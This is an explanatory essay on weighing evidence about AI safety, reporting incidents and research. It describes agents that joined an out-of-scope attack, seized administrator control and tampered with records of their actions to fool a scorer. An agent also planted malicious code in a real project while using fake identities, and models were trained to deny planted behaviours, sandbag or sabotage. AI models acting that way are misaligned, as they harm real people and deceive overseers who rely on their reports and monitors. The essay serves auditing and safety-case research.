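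Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it. Calculating a likelihood ratio for ethical doubt would require counts of doubters among both the agents that joined and those that held back. But since so few held back, most doubters must also have joined, unless doubts were very rare. Like the warnings Claude wrote before forbidden tool calls, these remarks are good evidence that an agent recognised a limit, but not that it would respect it.

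The investigators also searched for agents that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, and none of them did it.

At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small trials. They wrote about this openly in their reasoning, naming the automated scorer as the target, and seemed not to expect the scorer to read it. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning text, although they aren't sure.

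Agents were less honest in what they wrote for outsiders than in their reasoning. For example, some described malicious files as routine diagnostics. The frank reasoning was therefore useful partly because the agents didn't expect it to count against them. It may become less useful if models learn that somebody reads it.

### Warning signs before the attack

According to OpenAI, an agent first messaged other agents on 12 May, to ask for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team had noticed. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the evaluations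 on 7 July. The agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. METR's investigation didn't cover the events in training or assess OpenAI's response.

All of these warnings came from actions. OpenAI's account of the preceding weeks includes no refusal, apology or self-report that pointed to the attack. The actions were milder versions of what followed, including unauthorised messages, internet access and control of other systems, so predicting the attack from them required much less extrapolation than predicting it from a chat reply.

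The reasoning contained warnings too, but OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of coding agents, not on research runs. When it later searched the reasoning from training, it found that cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more common over the training runs that produced the main model. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. But OpenAI made the claim after learning what to look for, and it doesn't say how many false alarms the system would have raised. Without that number, the early alert doesn't show that the system can distinguish a real threat from ordinary activity.

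### How often agents behave this way

People investigate incidents because something went wrong, so a collection of incidents can't show how common such conduct is. METR's main set of transcripts has a similar selection problem, because it came from a search for agents that had used the main message board.

OpenAI also withheld the exact number of agents it launched. The share that joined the attack was 3.5% if there were 20,000 agents and 0.8% if there were 90,000. Among agents that had already been exchanging messages for several hours, it was over 90%. The rate depended so heavily on the agent's situation that quoting any one of these figures as the model's tendency to attack would be misleading. Task difficulty was a large part of that situation. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

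OpenAI had also switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products, and the agents lacked the usual system prompts. In preliminary tests after the incident, restoring the standard system prompt and surrounding software reduced the tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. The attack is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often customers' agents do such things, though it is better evidence of what the models may do when a company relies on the models to restrain themselves.

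In the other July incident, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents access to the live internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, 10 runs (about 8%) contained a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
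|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The overall 8% depends on how often AISI ran each model, so the separate rates are more informative. The other five models had no events in 44 runs, but this is weak evidence because the upper limit on their rate is about 7% even if they are treated as one model. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the actions came from a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

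That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anyone judging the agent by its public messages would have relied on text it wrote to deceive them.

AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it thought the scenario was fictional. The same ambiguity arises in tests that a model may recognise as tests, but here the agent was dealing with real people. The setup also contributed to the agents' behaviour. AISI hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. In other runs, the agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed.

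## Models with planted behaviours

After the July incidents, investigators had to work out what the agents were inclined to do, without a known answer to check their conclusions against. The same problem makes it hard to test any cue. To find the likelihood ratio of a denial, for example, a researcher has to know which models have a behaviour, then compare how often those models deny it with how often models without it do.

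Researchers can train a behaviour into a model so that they know what there is to find. They then give the model to an investigator who doesn't know what they planted, and compare the investigator's conclusion with the behaviour they planted.

### Building AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 such models in *AuditBench*. Each is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, some models give only praise to users who work at Anthropic, and others withhold information from users who might harm animals.

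Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 chats that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half, the "document models", learned theirs from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They collected chats in which a questioner got a model playing PRISM-4 to confess, and used another model to rewrite the replies without the confession. The lighter version trained the models on the rewritten replies. The stronger version, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also trained them away from the original confessions. The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways and trained against confession in two ways, which produced the 56 models.

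### What a denial is worth

Sheshadri and colleagues counted a reply as a confession if it explicitly mentioned the hidden behaviour. The table gives the confession rates they found with prompts designed to elicit confessions. The likelihood ratios measure how strongly a reply with no confession favours the model not having the behaviour. They assume that a model without the behaviour never confesses to it.

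| How the model learned the behaviour | Confessions before training against them | Confessions after KTO | Likelihood ratio before | Likelihood ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example chats | 9% | 1% | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Documents | 51% | 2% | 2.04 | 1.02 |

Suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to be clean or to be a document model without KTO training. One reply without a confession raises the probability that the model is clean to 67%. If the alternative is a document model trained with KTO, the same reply raises that probability to only 50.5%, so it provides almost no evidence that the model is clean.

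Even before this training, denials from the models that learned from example chats were weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. These models seldom described their behaviour when asked, perhaps because they had learned it without reading a description of it. A false denial can therefore come from a model that never learned to describe its behaviour, as well as from one that learned to hide it.

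The KTO figures come from the first release of AuditBench, before the researchers found an error in the KTO training data and retrained those models. In the corrected version, KTO still suppresses confessions more than the lighter training does.

Some ways of extracting confessions from models also produce false ones, which weakens a confession as evidence. One AuditBench tool added an "honesty" direction to a model's activations, and the model then often admitted to misconduct it had no tendency towards.

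In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of models and trained a single add-on that makes such models describe what they have learned. With the add-on attached, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models correctly described their behaviour at least some of the time. The researchers also measured false reports.

The researchers also attached it to two models that another team had trained to do badly on ability tests on purpose. It reported this behaviour in 33.0% of their replies, but also in 15.8% of replies from AuditBench models that had no such training. A single report therefore has a modest likelihood ratio of about 2.1, though ten other detection methods had failed to identify the two models reliably.

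### An AI investigator's results

AuditBench uses an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator because people can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer. The agent talks to a model, with or without one additional tool, until it has produced about 25,000 tokens. It then makes ten guesses, and an LLM judge counts the run as a success if any guess matches the planted behaviour. Each result is based on 896 runs, 16 per model.

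| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many contexts in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the start of the reply supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries from a standard audit | 30.9% |
| "Honesty" direction added to activations | 22.3% |

In the best tool, a helper model writes up to 100 varied openings, and the model under investigation continues each one as plain text outside the chat format. When the agent had the same three abilities but had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with conversation alone, so the improvement seems to come mainly from the number and variety of prompts.

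Success depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs on models trained on documents, but in only about 31%, by inference, on models trained on example chats. When a document-trained model continues a raw text, it probably produces text like the documents it was trained on.

Shenoy and colleagues gave the same kind of agent their add-on and reported 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The best earlier tool gets 58.0% on the corrected AuditBench, so the add-on's lead is uncertain until someone tests both on the corrected models.

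All these percentages are hit rates. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the scoring doesn't penalise the agent for nine wrong guesses, so the results don't show how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none.

### When more evidence made the agent worse

The standard audit in the table is Petri, an automated tool that turns 106 prepared instructions into test conversations. Giving the investigator access to summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations lowered its overall success rate, but the effect differed greatly between behaviours. With the summaries, it identified a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with conversation alone, but it identified the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37, down from 60.

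The gain of 24 runs and the loss of 23 would nearly cancel out in an average. Extra evidence complemented conversation when a behaviour took several turns to appear, as deference often does, but distracted the agent when a few direct questions would have been enough. Most of Petri's prepared scenarios offered opportunities for sabotage, which have little to do with animal welfare. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, but AuditBench used the first version.

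Agents that read the summaries could still hold the conversations that had worked before, but they questioned the model about a third as often. Half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The "honesty" direction caused a similar problem, because it produced false admissions that gave the agent misleading leads.

Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons a tool can produce useful evidence without helping the agent. One is distraction, and another is that agents underuse their tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could supply the start of a reply, they often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

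The remaining reason is that recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than thinking of the answer. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the outputs the tests expected. An internal tool pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but agents took this for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour.

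### Tools that look inside the model

AuditBench also tested five tools that read or change a model's activations. Their effect depended on how the model had been trained. On models trained on documents, with the lighter training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on example chats, with the same lighter training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models trained with KTO, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the tools than with conversation alone.

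Looking inside the model could still help a lot with a single behaviour. Some document models gave sceptical answers about AI regulation when users asked about specific laws, and conversation alone exposed this in one of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into labelled features, showed features related to regulation and raised the count to eight. A model that describes activations in words raised it to 14. But two of the tools that send many varied prompts reached 15 without looking inside the model.

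### The 2025 auditing game

In an earlier game with human investigators, Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in its reward model, the system that scores replies during training. The flaws included giving higher scores to replies that recommended films and to recipes that contained chocolate. The model learned to include these features and to conceal why. Three of the four teams that investigated it found the hidden objective.

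The result from only four teams is weak evidence about which kinds of access matter most. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a repeat of the game with AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use internal tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The data search and the internal tools were key to winning. In AuditBench, by contrast, the best results came from varied prompts, but the investigator had no training data to search. Anthropic developed its agents on the same game it used to test them, so the 13% and 42% may be too high.

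The same method can give different results on a close copy of a planted behaviour. In the original auditing game, asking the model to continue a text about "the assistant" revealed something about its flaws in 11.4% of attempts. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. After they trained it against confession, the method revealed almost nothing.

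With Shenoy and colleagues' add-on, the copy later disclosed 16 of its 52 biases, compared with two without it. The copy never disclosed that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model. An investigator who relied on these disclosures would have learned some of the model's habits but not the aim behind them.

### Adding models with nothing to find

Measuring false alarms requires testing models that have no planted behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then classified all five correctly within two hours.

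The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it left much of this out of the overall report, and the sabotage stood out less in the averages because even the benign models sometimes misbehaved. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the most suspicious conversations.

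Two clean models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. An auditor who wrongly flagged three out of four clean models would still clear both about 6% of the time. The sabotaging models were also easy to detect, since Anthropic hadn't trained them to hide their sabotage.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) paired each model that had a planted behaviour with a control. Five small models misbehaved only when told in the system prompt that nobody would review their replies, and their five controls never did. Ten methods of provoking the behaviour worked equally often on both groups, so none of them distinguished the groups.

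The researchers then fine-tuned all ten models on blatant examples of the behaviour, changing only a small share of each model's parameters. The models that already had the behaviour took it up more strongly than their controls. How readily a model learns a behaviour can therefore be a cue that it already had it, even when its replies give no sign of it. The method needs examples of the behaviour, so it only works for behaviours that an auditor already suspects.

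### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

A planted behaviour may be a poor stand-in for one that arises in ordinary training. It could be easier to find, because a short, narrow round of training leaves traces in a model's activations that a more gradual process might not. It could also be harder to find if the model has been trained to deny it, which ordinary training may never do.

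One of Shenoy and colleagues' experiments supports the first worry. They usually train the add-on with an ordinary model and then use it to detect behaviours planted later. For two AuditBench behaviours, this produced correct descriptions in 22% to 26% of replies. When the model already had the behaviour when they trained the add-on, the rate fell to 8% to 10%. The add-on seems to work best on recent changes, which would not include a behaviour from early training.

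AuditBench can't show how large the difference is, but it does show how much the method of planting matters. Averaged across tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both kinds had the same 14 behaviours. A success rate on planted behaviours is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on natural ones. Failures are more informative, because the denial results show that a model can have a behaviour and almost never admit to it. A denial therefore needs other evidence to support it, even though nobody knows how often ordinary training produces such models.

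A model can also have unusual behaviours that nobody meant to plant. Because of the error in the KTO data, some AuditBench models wrote the user's next message after finishing their own. The researchers found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they scanned. An investigator who reported it would have been marked wrong, even though the model did behave that way. A planted behaviour may also be too weak for a fair test. Kane and colleagues tested their method on seven of AuditBench's smaller models, which are based on Qwen3-14B, chosen beforehand by how clearly each one showed its planted behaviour.

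The most direct way to answer the objection is to test a method on natural behaviours too. Kane and colleagues did this with Google's Gemma 3 27B, which expresses apparent distress after several turns, and with a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With only 5% of its trainable parameters free to change, the Qwen model reached 64% of the level of false claims it reached with all of them free. The equivalent figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had never found in that model.

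The method worked on two behaviours that nobody had planted. But the researchers chose both because others had already found them, and they didn't measure how often the method misses a behaviour or reports one that isn't there.

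## Combining cues into an argument about safety

An auditor can use several imperfect methods on the same model. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the methods miss the same problems.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

In the earlier pool of 100 chatbots, 80 are safe and 20 are unsafe, so the odds of safety start at 4 to 1. An observer now checks each chatbot for three cues: a refusal in chat, a run with tools and no unsafe calls, and a reassuring self-report. Each cue appears in all the safe chatbots and a third of the unsafe ones, so its likelihood ratio is 3.

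If the cues are independent among the unsafe chatbots, only one in 27 of them shows all three. The ratios multiply to 27, the odds rise to 108 to 1, and a chatbot that shows all three cues is about 99% likely to be safe. But the same third of the unsafe chatbots may show every cue. The last two cues then add no information, the odds rise only to 12 to 1, and the probability is about 92%.

One rule covers both cases:

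Final odds = initial odds × LR(A) × LR(B, given A) × LR(C, given A and B)

LR is the likelihood ratio, and A, B and C are the cues. LR(B, given A) compares how often safe and unsafe chatbots show B, counting only those that have shown A. If B repeats A, all of those chatbots show B whether they are safe or not, so the ratio is 1.

Most real cues overlap only partly. Suppose training has taught four of the 20 unsafe chatbots to look careful in every check the observer uses, while the other 16 show each cue independently one time in six. Each cue still appears in a third of the unsafe chatbots, so its ratio is still 3. All three cues together raise the probability of safety to about 95%. A hundred more cues of the same kind would leave it at about 95%, just as repeatedly passing tests can't rule out that a model is safe only when tested. The observer would learn more from one check that those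 four chatbots might fail.

The absence of a cue is also evidence. If 90% of safe chatbots and 30% of unsafe ones show each cue, its presence has a likelihood ratio of 3 and its absence a likelihood ratio of one seventh. If the cues are independent, finding two but not a third would raise the odds of safety from 4 to 1 to only about 5.1 to 1, or 84%. If a developer published only the two favourable results, the evidence would appear to support odds of 36 to 1, or 97%.

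### How cues come to repeat each other

Cues can overlap because their prompts have the same format. A model that refuses a blunt question about nerve agents will probably refuse a blunt question about another poison. Kaur's correction for families of similar prompts handles this within one benchmark, but two benchmarks can also overlap if both consist of blunt questions in a chat window.

A shared grader has a similar effect. If a guard model treats apologies as a sign of safety, every benchmark it grades will overstate the safety of the same apologetic chatbots. A different grader helps only if it makes different mistakes, and choosing one from another company may not be enough. Contreras barred LLM judges from rating models made by their own provider, yet the judges' ratings of responsiveness still matched the models' self-reports much more closely than human ratings did.

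Training data can link cues that look different. The same chat examples may teach a model both to refuse harmful requests and to describe itself as careful. Its refusals and self-reports would then agree because of those examples, which may have had little effect on its tool calls.

Several results can also depend on the same assumption about the model. For example, a benchmark score, a simulated office task and an automated audit may all rely on the assumption that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. If that assumption is false, all three results could be too favourable, even if the tests look very different.

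### When AI agents produce the evidence

Shared assumptions become harder to find as the amount of evidence grows. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next model is safe. This research would ultimately produce an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The paper argues that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone and no single piece of research is mistaken.

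Their example is a set of ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. The reader doesn't know that all ten depend on the same theory of how models come to behave as they do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each paper alone would double the odds that the model isn't scheming. If the papers were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 1,024. But if there is a one in ten chance that the theory is wrong and that a scheming model would have produced the same ten results, the papers can multiply the odds by at most 10. Ten more papers that rely on the theory wouldn't help, but an experiment that tests the theory might.

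Human researchers and their reviewers also share methods and biases. AI agents add another source of overlap, because copies of one model have the same weights and training. Training on human approval makes the problem worse, since the remaining errors tend to be ones reviewers don't notice.

Checking the papers two at a time may not reveal how their results depend on one another. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records on a card whether they match. Knowing one of the three results doesn't help predict either of the others, but knowing any two determines the third. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of research results can depend on one another in this way. These dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out becomes unreliable at once.

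An agent could pick out a few key papers, which would leave less overlap, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues mention another possible aid from safety engineering, a Bayesian network that maps which conclusions depend on which assumptions. However, a network can only include assumptions that somebody has noticed.

The warning rests on argument rather than measurement, and nobody knows how strongly the errors of AI research agents are correlated in practice. One proposal is to measure how well agents forecast sets of related events. But the warning doesn't depend on a strong correlation, because even a one in ten doubt was enough to limit what the ten papers could show.

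### Several tendencies, several methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gives psychologists a way to check whether measures agree because of the trait being measured or the method used. It treats every test as a combination of the two. For example, a questionnaire about honesty measures partly honesty and partly how someone fills in questionnaires. Agreement between very different methods is therefore evidence that a measure is valid, whereas agreement between two very similar ones shows that it is reliable.

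They therefore recommend measuring several traits with several methods and correlating all the results. In the resulting matrix, they look for four things:

- Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree well above zero.
- That agreement should be higher than the agreement between different traits measured by different methods.
- It should also be higher than the agreement between different traits measured by the same method.
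- The traits should be related to each other in the same pattern whichever methods are used.

One of their examples uses two methods to measure people's attitudes to their father and their boss. People were interviewed, and they also chose words from a list to describe each person. In the interviews, attitudes to father and boss had a correlation of 0.64. But the correlation between the interview and the list was 0.40 for attitudes to the father and −0.10 for attitudes to the boss. Because the two methods gave inconsistent results for the boss, the 0.64 was poor evidence of a general attitude to authority, or of anything else beyond how people talk in interviews.

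Another example resembles the problem with models' self-reports. Officers rated their own leadership on 11 qualities, and their subordinates rated them on the same 11. The agreement between the two ratings was higher than the correlations between unrelated qualities for only one quality, and even there it was just 0.29.

The same comparison works for language models. For example, researchers could score 60 models on two tendencies, protecting private data and avoiding fraud, and measure each by refusals in chat, actions with tools and self-reports. The correlations here are invented, and the last column gives the higher value where there are two.

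| Methods | Privacy with privacy | Fraud with fraud | Privacy with fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | – | – | 0.80 |
| Tool actions only | – | – | 0.35 |
| Self-reports only | – | – | 0.85 |
| Refusals with tool actions | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Refusals with self-reports | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Tool actions with self-reports | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Models that protect private data when using tools are only somewhat more likely to avoid fraud when using them. The tool actions therefore give less support for one general tendency to behave well than someone might infer from the 0.80 for refusals alone.

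A model's refusals partly predict how it acts through tools. Refusing privacy violations correlates more with protecting privacy through tools (0.45) than with avoiding fraud through tools (0.20). But a model's refusals about privacy predict its refusals about fraud much better than they predict what it does with private data. Much of the refusal score therefore reflects something about refusing in general.

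For a claim about agents, an observer should give the self-reports almost no weight, even if they are reassuring and agree with the refusals. The self-reports hardly match the tool actions. They agree with the refusals slightly better than the tool actions do, but what a model says about privacy matches its refusals about fraud almost as closely as its refusals about privacy. A general habit of sounding careful in chat would produce that pattern.

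A matrix like this shows which cues overlap, but it doesn't give their likelihood ratios. It also needs data from many models. With only 25, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.72, which is too wide to distinguish it confidently from 0.20.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies three of the four comparisons to language models that play invented people. It reports 360 tests covering six personality traits. In 99% of the tests, agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait was significantly above zero. In 79%, it was higher than agreement between different traits measured by different methods, and in 71%, it was higher than agreement between different traits measured by the same method. Only 68% passed all three comparisons, so checking agreement alone would have approved many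 measures that didn't clearly separate one trait from another. Researchers had also assigned these characters to the models, and assigned characters are probably easier to measure than tendencies nobody planned.

The comparison means little unless the methods are very different. Contreras built a matrix from the models' answers to the new questionnaire and their scores on an established personality questionnaire. Both are self-ratings, so agreement between them is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. The human ratings of the models' replies were a more independent check.

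### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Engineers in several dangerous industries combine their evidence in a safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. The paper suggests that several independent arguments might make a decent case even if each one has flaws, which is the same idea as multiplying likelihood ratios.

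In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming. The first was stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight stops anyone less skilled. The second was basic situational awareness, which includes knowing and being able to use facts about itself and its deployment. DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. It concluded from the results that Gemini lacked both abilities and so couldn't cause severe harm by scheming.

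The argument is attractive because it doesn't require proof that the model's aims are good, which would be much harder to provide. The conclusion could also survive a mistake about one of the two abilities, since lacking either would be enough. Suppose there is a 10% chance that DeepMind is wrong about stealth and a 10% chance that it is wrong about awareness. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of both is only 1%. But if there is a 5% chance that Gemini deliberately did badly on all the tests, the chance of being wrong about both is at least 5%.

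### What the external reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) reports what six reviewers found after examining the case for about a day a week over three months. They praise DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly, admitting possible objections and releasing its tests. They also found a lot to criticise, which isn't surprising because they set out to show that the system was unsafe, a standard way to counter a developer's confirmation bias.

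For each claim, they asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They graded the answers in words, on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It doesn't robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
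| It doesn't reliably show the aware behaviour that DeepMind's tasks measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

Most of the evidence that the model lacked excellent stealth came from two of the five stealth tests. One required a complete cover-up, and the other required the model to get prohibited content past a monitoring system. A model with excellent stealth should have done better on both. Failure on the other three was weaker evidence because it had too many possible explanations, such as poor planning or weak persuasion.

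In nine of the 11 awareness tests, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count the 11 as roughly three distinct tests. If each distinct test had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, three would multiply the odds by about 3.4, while 11 independent tests would multiply them by about 86. A model could also fail a test because it was bad at using tools, or because it understood its situation but didn't act on it.

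The claims about deployment had less support because the tests mainly examined the model by itself. In deployment, other software may give a model tools, a memory and information about its surroundings. Someone might also give the model a prompt containing the facts it failed to discover in the test.

Barrett and colleagues chose not to publish numerical likelihood ratios because they considered the numbers too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Their main disagreements with DeepMind were also about what the tests measured and whether the results carried over to deployment, and more exact arithmetic wouldn't settle either question. They found the exercise useful because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but said the grades themselves weren't directly useful.

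Their caution about giving a single overall figure seems right. But a word like "moderate" also rests on unstated assumptions, and another team might use it differently. Publishing a range of ratios for one or two important tests, with reasons, would have let readers see where they disagreed.

### Whether the case needed more than tests

The reviewers also doubt that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. They point to CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million computers, and to the faulty trading software that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Both incidents resulted from access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls, and neither company's staff had to hide anything.

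These examples are good evidence against the broad claim that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm. They are weaker evidence about scheming, because both were accidents, and a schemer may have to avoid suspicion for much longer. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

Another objection is that testing from the outside could never be enough. Barrett and colleagues say that safety engineers typically require a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about three billion trials without a failure to show this by testing alone.

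*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a related criticism of AI safety cases in general. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not just because test planes didn't crash. The paper says developers should identify dangers before building an AI system and keep updating the safety case until they retire the system. Otherwise the case may become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision somebody has already made.

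Evidence about development is valuable partly because it can fail in different ways from a test. Recognising every test wouldn't let a model change the record of what its developers trained it on. But engineers understand how a wing's design affects its strength far better than anyone understands how training examples affect a model's tendencies. A careful development process is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for an aircraft.

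How serious these gaps are depends on what DeepMind intended the case for. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, but they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had meant it only as research. As research, the case presents DeepMind's reasoning unusually openly, but it would not be enough as the sole basis for giving a powerful model wide access to Google's systems.

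### Layers of evidence and a single score

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends reporting three layers separately: what a model can do, how well its safe behaviour holds up under pressure, and how much its developer discloses about testing and oversight. A company that compares many models may prefer one safety score to a long argument. But if that score averaged the layers, excellent documentation could offset a model's vulnerability to simple jailbreaks, even though documentation doesn't stop attacks.

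Separate results are useful even within one layer. In its June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model refuses malicious programming requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more. It starts fewer risky actions on its own initiative but is slightly easier to mislead with a harmful system prompt. A company that writes its own system prompts should weigh these changes differently from one that lets customers write them, and neither could see the changes in an average.

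Somebody still has to decide whether to release the model, and reporting the layers separately lets them set a minimum for each, so that a strong result in one can't excuse a failure in another. Separate reporting also makes it easier to notice when an added source of evidence worsens the assessment, as Petri's summaries did for some of the behaviours in AuditBench.

### How Anthropic combines evidence in a system card

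A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's cards draw on many kinds of evidence. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists tests of safeguards, honesty, and safety when the model acts as an agent, along with investigations of evaluation awareness and of the model's ability to carry out sabotage.

Anthropic has relied heavily on comparison between models to reach an overall verdict. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) starts from an earlier assessment that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. It then reports that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties.

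This argument combines evidence about capability with evidence about dispositions, and each can partly make up for gaps in the other. If the tests missed a bad tendency in Opus 5, the model's limited abilities might still keep the harm small. The comparison also saves work, because Anthropic doesn't have to build a complete argument for every new model.

A mistake about Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5, so the two favourable verdicts aren't independent. A regulator who counted them as separate successes would be counting much of the same evidence twice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 had used a similar comparison in May. Its overall conclusion about severe risks was that the model didn't advance the frontier of capability beyond the company's most capable model.

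A forum post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, points to another kind of overlap. Many of Anthropic's evaluator models came from the same family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The post also argues that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness and that monitors can't catch reasoning a model never writes down. It claims that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Anthropic could test for shared assumptions by having people and models from other companies grade the same transcripts, then checking whether the verdicts change.

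New evidence can also affect several judgements at once. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes one judgement to "increased uncertainty" after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. If an incident lowers confidence in one model, it should also lower confidence in every later model that Anthropic cleared by comparison with that one.
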